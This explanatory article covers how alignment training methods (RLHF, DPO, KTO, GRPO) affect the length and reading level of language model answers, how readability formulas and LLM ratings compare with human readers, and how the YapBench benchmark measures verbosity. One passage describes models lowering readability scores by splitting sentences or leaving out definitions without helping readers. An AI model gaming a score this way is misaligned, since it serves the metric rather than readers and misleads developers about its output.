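# Controlling the reading level and length of language model outputs in alignment training

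## How alignment training works and where writing style enters it

Alignment training follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In alignment training, developers adjust the model's answers towards preferences they have stated or collected, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. This training also affects how long the answers are and how much schooling a reader needs to follow them, often unintentionally.

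Suppose a user asks why her ears pop when a plane takes off. One answer reads: "The air pressure in the cabin drops as the plane climbs. The air behind your eardrum pushes outward until a small tube to your throat opens and lets some of it out. Swallowing helps." Another reads: "The sensation results from a pressure differential across the tympanic membrane. As cabin altitude increases, ambient pressure declines, while gas in the middle ear cavity retains its earlier pressure and displaces the membrane laterally. Equalisation occurs when the Eustachian tube, which connects the middle ear to the nasopharynx, opens, either passively once the differential is sufficient or through contraction of the tensor veli palatini during swallowing or yawning. Congestion from an upper respiratory infection can obstruct the tube, so travellers with a cold may experience prolonged discomfort."

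Both answers are accurate. One rater might choose the second because it looks thorough or because the remark about colds is useful. Another might choose the first because it answers the question in ten seconds. Either way, the training data records only the choice, without the reason, so a single label combines the effects of length, vocabulary and the additional fact.

### From example answers to a reward

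The standard procedure goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the examples, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict each one token by token (a word or a piece of one). The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.

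The contractors then ranked answers that the models had written, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36.

To turn pairs into something a model can optimise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

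$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferable to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

Nobody can observe $r$ directly, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ (with adjustable weights $\phi$), to estimate it from the pairs. Training minimises

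$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones.

The Bradley-Terry assumption fits real raters imperfectly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of preference methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when different attributes decide each comparison. Raters also differ from one another, and pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of preferences among them. This matters particularly for reading level, because a physician and a twelve-year-old might reasonably choose opposite answers to the question about ears, and a single reward function can only average their preferences.

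### The RLHF objective

The third stage gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

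The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ in reply to $x$. Prompts come from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, so the first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Without the penalty, the policy could start writing kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

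The objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows how a slight taste in the data can become a strong habit in the model. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take the ratio for two answers and $Z(x)$ disappears: training multiplies the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by $\exp\big((r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta\big)$. Now let the reward model score the technical answer about ears 0.1 above the plain one. Under Bradley-Terry that lead corresponds to raters choosing it 52.5% of the time, which is barely a preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the technical answer rise by a factor of 2.7. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value that Ouyang and colleagues used, the factor is about 150. A real training run may stop far short of the optimum,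 but it moves in that direction on every prompt where the reward model has the same leaning.

### DPO, KTO and GRPO

RLHF in this form is expensive, since it needs a separate reward model and fresh answers from the policy throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without both. They rearranged the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward through the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels and leaves a loss that developers can compute directly from the pairs:

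$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each gradient step on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by how badly the policy currently orders it. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the policy orders a pair correctly by a margin of 2, its weight falls to about 0.12. The update applies to the whole answer, so if the technical answer won, "tensor veli palatini" becomes more probable along with the advice about colds.

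Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (*KTO*; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. Its objective is based on the idea from prospect theory that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against a reference point. It compares the log-ratio $r_\theta = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A desirable answer has the value $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$ and an undesirable one has the value $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))$. Training raises the average value, and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of label counts. These labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons, but a label on one long answer does not show how a shorter one would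 have been labelled.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the training system turns their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, while a KL term again keeps the policy close to the reference model. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. Because an answer's advantage is measured only against the other answers in its group, developers often sample many answers per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)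 explains. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64.

Developers now tend to combine these methods. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual components of modern training, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents a model that went through them in that order. In the last stage of that model's training, a fixed rule replaced the reward model and checked, for example, whether a mathematical answer was right. According to *PaperGym* (2026), verifiable rewards of this kind have become the dominant way to train reasoning.

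### Where style enters

Writing style enters this procedure at four points: the example answers, the raters' choices, the arithmetic of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the final judge's verdict.

SFT teaches a model style as well as content, so a model that imitates contractors' answers picks up their typical length and vocabulary. It then becomes the reference model for the next stage, which helps preserve those habits by penalizing departures from it. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped SFT and trained Llama models directly with DPO, the models rambled and invented whole conversations.

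At the second point, the effect on style depends on who the raters are and what instructions they get. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors guidelines that counted clear language as part of helpfulness and warned against rambling. Even so, the finished model would sometimes "give long hedging answers to simple questions". The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted. They were not typical readers either, since 17 of the 19 who answered a survey had an undergraduate or a master's degree. The researchers did not test whether education affected the choices, but a rater who reads technical prose easily has little reason to mark it down. The contractors also disagreed fairly often, with any two of those who worked on training making the same choice about 73% of the time.

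The rater may also be a model. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model of its own judge each pair of answers four times in random order and kept the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset to keep length from influencing the reward. Developers can also reward style on purpose. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style and answer length among the things developers might reward besides correctness. It also describes rubrics, in which a language model scores an answer against written criteria and the system combines the scores into one number.

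The optimiser can strengthen a stylistic signal that was weak in the data. The factor of 150 above is one example, and GRPO's normalisation is another. Suppose a policy writes four correct answers to a prompt, and three earn a reward of 1.00 while the fourth earns 1.01 for a slightly more pleasing style. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the fourth answer an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if it were the only correct answer of the four. When the answers in a group are otherwise equal, a trivial difference in style therefore affects the update as much as a difference in correctness would. Length also has its own effects in both DPO and GRPO, because both methods sum quantities over the tokens of an answer.

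Judging is the last stage, but it affects training because developers use the verdicts to decide which model and method to keep. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. Ouyang and colleagues, who used human judges, put helpfulness first in the training labels but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also used the reward model to choose among candidate SFT models, so it influenced the result before reinforcement learning began. Ethayarajh and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. They asked GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so a win does not show which of the three decided it. LLM judges can also have a length bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its length, independently of its quality.

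Preference data may leave out some style goals. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) give reading level as an example in *Unified Preference Optimization*. A developer might want answers at a particular school grade, but DPO can't target that grade precisely unless people label data for it, which is expensive. They treat such a goal as an auxiliary objective, which the developer chooses and optimises alongside the raters' preferences.

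### The visible answer and the reasoning trace

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace, often hidden from the user, in which they try approaches and check results before answering. Training can put quite different pressures on the trace and the visible answer. DeepSeek-AI trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct results and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and was hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one passage.

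For the successor, *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the intended language. This made the trace more readable but slightly lowered performance. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary shown to the user, while the safety reward model also scored the trace. Raters' preferences about prose therefore influenced the summary but had little direct effect on the trace.

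In a reasoning model, a reported rise in "response length" may come almost entirely from the reasoning trace, while the answers users read may be no longer than before. Here, reading level and length refer to the visible answer, except where a source counts the trace and the answer together.

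## Measuring reading level

A readability formula computes a score from a few surface features of a text, such as the length of its words and sentences. Many formulas express the score as a reading grade level, an estimate of the US school grade a reader must have reached to follow the text. The formulas take very little computation, which makes them convenient for training and testing language models, but they don't measure most of what makes an explanation clear.

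### The two Flesch formulas

Rudolf Flesch published the Reading Ease formula in 1948:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{W}{S} - 84.6\,\frac{Y}{W}$$

Here $W$ is the number of words, $S$ the number of sentences and $Y$ the number of syllables. Higher scores mean easier text. In the documentation of Textstat, a widely used Python library for readability scores, scores of 60 to 69 are labeled "standard" and scores of 0 to 29 "very confusing". The highest possible score is 121.22, for a text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word, and the score has no lower limit.

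In 1975 Peter Kincaid and colleagues, working for the US Navy, gave the same two ratios new weights so that the result would be a school grade:

$$\text{Flesch-Kincaid grade} = 0.39\,\frac{W}{S} + 11.8\,\frac{Y}{W} - 15.59$$

Ten more words per sentence add 3.9 grades. One more syllable in every tenth word adds about 1.2.

The weights come from regression on reading comprehension scores, as Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*. Flesch used the grade levels of children who had answered test questions. He wrote that data on how easily adults read would have been far better, but nobody had collected any. Kincaid's team used cloze tests, in which readers fill in words deleted from a passage. Both sets of weights describe how difficulty varied with word and sentence length across existing passages,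 so they don't show that shortening a passage's sentences makes it easier to read.

### Splitting a sentence

The following sentence has 20 words and 32 syllables: "The pressure in the cabin declines as the aircraft climbs, and air behind the eardrum expands until swallowing releases it." Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is $0.39 \times 20 + 11.8 \times 1.6 - 15.59 = 11.1$. Replacing the comma with a full stop makes two sentences of ten words each and lowers the grade to $0.39 \times 10 + 11.8 \times 1.6 - 15.59 = 7.2$. Reading Ease rises from 51.2 ("fairly difficult") to 61.3 ("standard"). The vocabulary and the explanation are unchanged, and the second sentence now starts with an unnecessary "And".

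Other formulas measure sentence length in much the same way but measure word difficulty differently. Gunning Fog uses the percentage of words with three or more syllables. SMOG uses the square root of the number of such words per sentence. The Automated Readability Index (ARI) and Coleman-Liau use characters per word, since software can count characters more reliably than syllables. Dale-Chall uses the percentage of words missing from a list of about 3,000 familiar ones.

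In the table, $\ell$ is the average number of words per sentence, $c$ the characters per word, $p$ the percentage of words with three or more syllables, $n$ the number of such words, and $d$ the percentage of words missing from the Dale-Chall list. The last column gives the example's scores before and after the split, calculated from hand counts that leave out punctuation.

| Formula | Calculation | One sentence → two |
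|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | $0.39\,\ell + 11.8\,Y/W - 15.59$ | 11.1 → 7.2 |
| Gunning Fog | $0.4\,(\ell + p)$ | 12.0 → 8.0 |
| SMOG | $1.043\sqrt{30\,n/S} + 3.1291$ | 11.2 → 8.8 |
| ARI | $4.71\,c + 0.5\,\ell - 21.43$ | 12.6 → 7.6 |
| Coleman-Liau | $5.88\,c - 29.6/\ell - 15.8$ | 12.7 → 11.2 |
| Dale-Chall | $0.1579\,d + 0.0496\,\ell$, plus 3.6365 if $d > 5$ | falls by 0.5 |

Textstat converts Dale-Chall scores to grades with a table in which one point covers roughly two grades, so the split lowers the estimate by about one grade. Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall change least because they depend mainly on vocabulary.

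### Textstat's consensus grade

The formulas often give different grades for the same text, so Textstat offers a function, `text_standard`, that combines them into one grade by choosing the most frequent result. Each grade formula contributes two results, its score rounded to the nearest whole number and its score rounded up, according to the code on TextStat's *Class* page for the Ruby version of the library. Reading Ease contributes according to the band its score falls in. By default, the function reports the grade as a phrase, such as "12th and 13th grade" in Textstat's sample output.

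Four of the formulas illustrate the vote. For the unsplit sentence, Flesch-Kincaid gives 11 and 12, Gunning Fog gives 12 twice, and ARI and Coleman-Liau each give 13 twice, so grade 13 wins with four votes. After the split, the votes in the same order are 7 and 8, 8 and 8, 8 and 8, and 11 and 12, so grade 8 wins with five. The consensus drops five grades, more than the Flesch-Kincaid score does. The library includes more formulas and counts syllables automatically, so its output may differ.

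Voting also makes the consensus grade unstable. A formula that scores 7.6 adds both its votes to grade 8, while one that scores 7.4 splits them between grades 7 and 8. A tiny change to the text can therefore change the consensus, while a larger one may not. When grades tie, the result depends on the order in which the code lists the formulas. An edit recorded in a copy of Textstat's code replaced a sorting step with a counter. With current versions of Python, the old step picks the tied grade that appeared last in the list, and the new one picks the first. Researchers who report a consensus grade should therefore state which version of Textstat they used.

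Averaging several readability formulas removes the jumps in individual scores. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model edits a passage until the mean of its Flesch-Kincaid, ARI, Coleman-Liau and Gunning Fog scores falls within a chosen band. Zhou and colleagues chose the mean because requiring every formula to land in a narrow band was often impossible. The example's mean score falls from 12.1 to 8.5, which moves it from the fourth of their five difficulty levels to the second. The mean still has the weakness that the four formulas share. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to control a computed score, not to have validated how difficult the text is for people.

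*Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) sorts seven formulas into three groups to keep similar formulas from outvoting the rest, and converts each score into one of six grade bands. Each group votes for the band its members agree on, or for the lowest band if they disagree, and the final grade is the majority or the median of the three votes. Taking the lowest band tilts the result towards easier grades. The paper leaves ARI out of the combination to use it as an independent check, but ARI is only partly independent, because a model that merely shortens its sentences also improves its ARI score.

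### Lowering the grade without helping the reader

Language models can reach a lower grade in several other ways, such as using acronyms. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a medical abstract about "GCDC", short for glycochenodeoxycholic acid. The abstract never explains what the substance is, but it scores grade 10.0 on Flesch-Kincaid, partly because its abbreviations are short. A children's text about wind turbines modelled on cottonwood leaves explains its subject well but scores 16.5, or postgraduate level, because it contains long words like "electricity" and "harvesting".

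Leaving out explanations can also lower the grade. Another summary in the same study mentions acute respiratory distress syndrome and immediately defines it as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated this summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9. The formula doesn't measure whether terms are defined, and a definition that lengthens its sentence raises the grade.

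Shuffling the words within each sentence of an answer, or reordering its sentences, doesn't change its score on any formula in the table. Yet coherence, fluency and redundancy all contribute to readability, according to the survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025). Both the survey and Cachola and colleagues cite Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), who showed that simple manipulations improve readability scores without making a text much easier to read.

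Human writers have little reason to exploit these gaps, but optimising a model against a score tends to produce text that does. Splitting a sentence is a smaller change for a policy than finding a better explanation, and it may raise a reward based on Flesch-Kincaid more. Some splits do help readers. When language teachers simplified the news articles that Gruteke Klein and colleagues used, average sentence length fell from 20.8 to 16.9 words, enough to lower the Flesch-Kincaid score by 1.5 grades. People read the simplified versions faster, but the teachers had also changed wording and cut material, so we cannot attribute the faster reading to shorter sentences alone.

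### Lists, code and missing full stops

The formulas assume ordinary prose with punctuation at the end of each sentence, which chatbot answers often lack. Suppose an answer contains five bullet points of eight words each, with no full stops. A program that recognises only full stops, question marks and exclamation marks treats the list as one 40-word sentence. A program that also ends sentences at line breaks finds five sentences of eight words. The first program gives the same text a Flesch-Kincaid score 12.5 grades higher than the second. A numbered list can cause the opposite error if the program takes the point after each number as the end of a sentence. Headings usually lack a full stop, so they become part of the sentence that follows.

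Computer code distorts the word counts. The variable name `calculate_monthly_payment` counts as one word of 25 characters. Replacing a five-letter word with it in a 50-word answer raises ARI by 1.9 grades. Web addresses and chemical names have similar effects.

Very short answers give absurd results. On Flesch-Kincaid, "Yes." scores grade −3.4 and "Absolutely." scores grade 32.0. SMOG's author calibrated it on samples of 30 sentences, so the textmetrics library returns an error for anything shorter. Textstat accepts as few as three sentences, according to its *Calculate statistical features from text*. Many chatbot answers have far fewer than 30 sentences, and a difference of a grade or two between individual answers may come from a handful of words.

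Rambling is a particular problem during training, when a model can temporarily stop ending its sentences. Sentence length alone adds 58.5 grades to the score of a 150-word answer without a full stop. If 99 answers in a test each score grade 8 and one rambling answer scores grade 70, the average rises to 8.6, which could look like a modest change in style across the whole set. The median would stay at 8. Developers who use a readability score as a reward can clip it to limit the effect of such outliers.

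It is safer to remove the formatting and score only the prose, or to avoid formatting in the first place. Oh and colleagues asked their model for plain text without bullet points when they generated training data. Either way, a reading grade means little for an answer that is mostly lists or code.

### Comparisons with human readers

Even on clean prose, recent studies find that the formulas correlate only weakly with readers' judgements. Cachola and colleagues used 60 summaries of scientific papers, written by either experts or GPT-3, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for how easy they were to read. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each formula's scores and the average ratings, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The correlation was only 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid, the most common measure in the research they surveyed. It was 0.10 for ARI, 0.21 for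 Gunning Fog, 0.29 for Reading Ease, 0.36 for Coleman-Liau and 0.37 for Dale-Chall.

With only sixty texts, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the order of the formulas is uncertain. Even so, Flesch-Kincaid ranked a set of research abstracts written for experts as the second most readable of ten collections of scientific summaries, behind only a collection for children.

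Single sentences are even harder to score. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) tested eight traditional formulas and 1,066 other features, from word frequency to grammatical structure, on 600 simplified sentences, each rated for simplicity by 15 crowdworkers. The strongest correlation with the ratings was about 0.2, and none of the eight formulas was among the ten best measures. Even 0.2 is probably an overestimate, because the highest of more than a thousand correlations will be partly due to chance.

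Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Readability Reconsidered*. They used five English datasets:

- summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity;
- CLEAR, a set of literary and informational excerpts that people had compared in pairs;
- GPT-4's answers to "why" questions from a dataset called ELI-Why, which people had labelled elementary, high school or graduate;
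- a smaller set of human-curated answers to such questions;
- explanations from ScienceQA, a collection of school science material for grades 1 to 12.

The table gives the size of Kendall's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. README++ classifies text by language-learning level, and the last row is a rating by the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

| Measure | Scientific summaries | CLEAR | ELI-Why (GPT-4) | ELI-Why (human) | ScienceQA |
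|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Flesch grade | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| README++ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 rating | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The formulas are somewhat informative, but none is consistently best. Dale-Chall performs best on the scientific summaries but poorly on ScienceQA. For GPT-4's answers, word count predicts people's labels better than any formula. Belem and colleagues attribute a similar pattern for sentence length to length bias in the generated answers, in which longer explanations had higher perceived levels. A study of reading level in model answers therefore also has to account for length.

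Oh and colleagues reported much better agreement. They trained six models for different school levels, from grades 1–2 to college, and asked 108 adults to rank the six answers to each question. The Kendall correlation between the intended and perceived order was 0.76, so participants put about 88% of pairs in the intended order. This task was easier because the answers spanned all school levels. The participants were also mostly university students estimating what children would understand. One gave an answer about computer networks the lowest mark for comprehensibility, reasoning that young children would struggle with the concept however clear the explanation.

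Gruteke Klein and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 638 adults, both native speakers and learners of English, as they read 162 newspaper paragraphs. Each person saw a paragraph in either its original or its simplified version. The researchers tested whether the change in a readability score between the two versions predicted the change in how long people looked at words, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. The six traditional formulas correlated weakly with these changes, and many of the correlations were statistically insignificant. Two commercial systems used in education, Lexile and TextEvaluator, did especially badly.

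Their design matters for alignment training because it compares two versions of the same content. Most formulas appeared to work better when the researchers compared different texts instead, which suggests that the formulas partly detect topic. Topic helps less in a preference pair, because both answers respond to the same prompt. The results are limited because the participants were all adults, the texts were news, and the simplifications were fairly mild. Simplification also tends to have little effect on native adult speakers' comprehension scores, even when it makes reading faster. A formula might still separate a college text from a primary-school text but fail to identify the easier of two similar answers.

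### CEFR classifiers and LLM ratings

The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) divides foreign-language proficiency into six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced users. A CEFR classifier is a model trained on texts that people have labelled with these levels. One such dataset, CEFR-SP, contains 17,000 English sentences. Because the classifier learns from examples, it can respond to features that fixed formulas leave out. README++, for instance, responds to information density and connecting words. It correlated more strongly than every traditional formula on four of the five datasets in Belem and colleagues' comparison, although several formulas did better on the human-curated answers.

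CEFR levels describe what a language learner can manage, which differs from what a native-speaking child can understand. A short explanation of inflation may use words that an intermediate learner knows and still be too abstract for an eight-year-old. The six levels are also a coarse scale for training, since an answer can improve noticeably without changing level. A classifier may also not measure what its name suggests. Belem and colleagues tested another trained model meant to rate readability and found that its scores had almost no relation to human judgements on most of the datasets. They suspect that it was rewarding texts for being clear and grammatical, which nearly all of them were.

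Asking a general language model to rate difficulty gives the closest match to human ratings. In Cachola and colleagues' study, ratings from five models had correlations with human ratings of between 0.45 and 0.56, all higher than the best readability formula's. The prompt told the models to assume an adult reader and not to use such formulas. The models' explanations referred to background knowledge and to whether the text explained its terms. People gave similar reasons in the 90 sets of explanations that Belem and colleagues analysed, where wording was the most common reason for a judgement. People also cited the level at which schools teach a topic, and they often mentioned examples and analogies when they called a text elementary.

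When Llama rated text on a scale from 0 to 100, it tended to penalise numbers and names such as "The Barber of Seville". On ScienceQA, 81% of its scores took one of three values, so two answers would often get the same score, leaving a training method no difference to learn from. Running a large model for every answer is also slower and more expensive than counting syllables.

The eye-tracking results are a more serious challenge to LLM ratings. Gruteke Klein and colleagues asked six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to assign school grades to the original and simplified paragraphs. Their grades predicted changes in reading behaviour no better than the older methods did, and different prompts gave similar results. An LLM rating can evidently match people's opinions about difficulty without measuring how much effort reading takes. In the ELI-Why data, where GPT-4 answered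 each question at several levels, Llama's ratings correlated with human labels only slightly better than word count did (0.49 against 0.46).

Surprisal came closest to predicting reading effort overall. It measures how unlikely a word is under a language model, as $-\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A text's score is the average over its words. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend wider use of surprisal, but they tested it only on text that people had written and edited. A language model's answers consist largely of words to which language models assign high probability, so surprisal could make them look easier to read than they are.

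## Measuring length and verbosity

Length is easier to measure than reading level because a program only has to count. Verbosity is length beyond what the prompt requires, so measuring it needs a standard for how long the answer should be.

### Characters, words and tokens

The plain answer about ears popping has 34 words and 182 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. The technical answer has 87 words and 608 characters, making it 2.6 times as long in words but 3.3 times as long in characters, because its words are longer. A character count therefore partly measures vocabulary. If training leads a model to write "discomfort" instead of "pain", its answers grow in characters but not in words.

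Character counts also depend on the language. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that answers averaged 1,734 characters for general English prompts but 1,157 for prompts in 13 other languages. They attribute the shorter answers to scripts such as Chinese and Korean, in which one character can stand for a syllable or a whole word. Word counts don't solve the problem, since Chinese has no spaces between words.

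Token counts depend on the model's tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build these vocabularies from different collections of text, so one tokenizer might keep "tympanic" whole while another splits it into three pieces. Two models that write the same answer can therefore have different token counts, and a small difference between models may come from their tokenizers alone. The count that a provider reports may also include a hidden reasoning trace.

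Tokens are a sensible unit of length within a single training run, because the policy and the reference model normally share a tokenizer. They are also the right unit for measuring cost, because commercial providers typically charge by the token.

### What a count misses

If a medical student asks how the middle ear adjusts to changes in cabin pressure, an 87-word technical answer might contain nothing she doesn't need. But if a passenger asks whether swallowing helps, "Yes" would be enough, and nearly all of those 87 words would be excess.

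Human ratings of verbosity can also diverge from length counts. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), annotators rated answers on several qualities, including verbosity, which averaged 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 4. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the average answer was three times as long (1,493 characters against 497), but the average verbosity rating rose only to 2.00. The prompts had also changed. The older ones were workplace tasks such as summarising a document or extracting facts from it, while most of the newer ones came from people's conversations with ChatGPT and may call for longer answers.

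A length count is enough for some purposes, such as computing length-controlled win rates, which correct a judge's verdicts for differences in length. To measure verbosity, researchers have compared an answer with a short one written in advance, a rater's sense of what the prompt asks for, or a compressed version of the same answer.

### Excess over a minimal answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each of their prompts and measured how far models went beyond it. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts in three categories:

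- 60 meaningless or ambiguous messages, such as ":):):)" or "fix this", which call for a brief acknowledgement or request for clarification;
- 126 factual questions with one short answer, such as "Who wrote 1984?";
- 118 requests for a single command or line of code.

For model $M$ and prompt $i$, the YapScore is the number of extra characters:

$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\; L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

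Here $L_i(M)$ is the length of the model's answer and $B_i$ the length of the minimal one. For "Who wrote 1984?" the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984, which he published in 1949." has 53 characters, so its YapScore is 40. Developers who reimplement the score should test it on their own examples, because some lengths in the paper's worked examples don't match the printed text. The paper lists one answer as 173 characters long, but a hand count gives 142.

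The YapIndex takes the median YapScore in each category and averages the three medians. GPT-5.2's medians are 190, 49.5 and 21, so its YapIndex is 86.8. A few extremely long answers have little effect on a median, and averaging the medians gives each category the same weight regardless of its size.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, counting a model twice if they ran it with reasoning both on and off. They used no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), so the models may behave differently in commercial chat products. They measured only the visible answer, excluding Markdown symbols. The table shows selected results, in characters.

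| Model | YapIndex | Ambiguous messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 126.3 | 129 | 248 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
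| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

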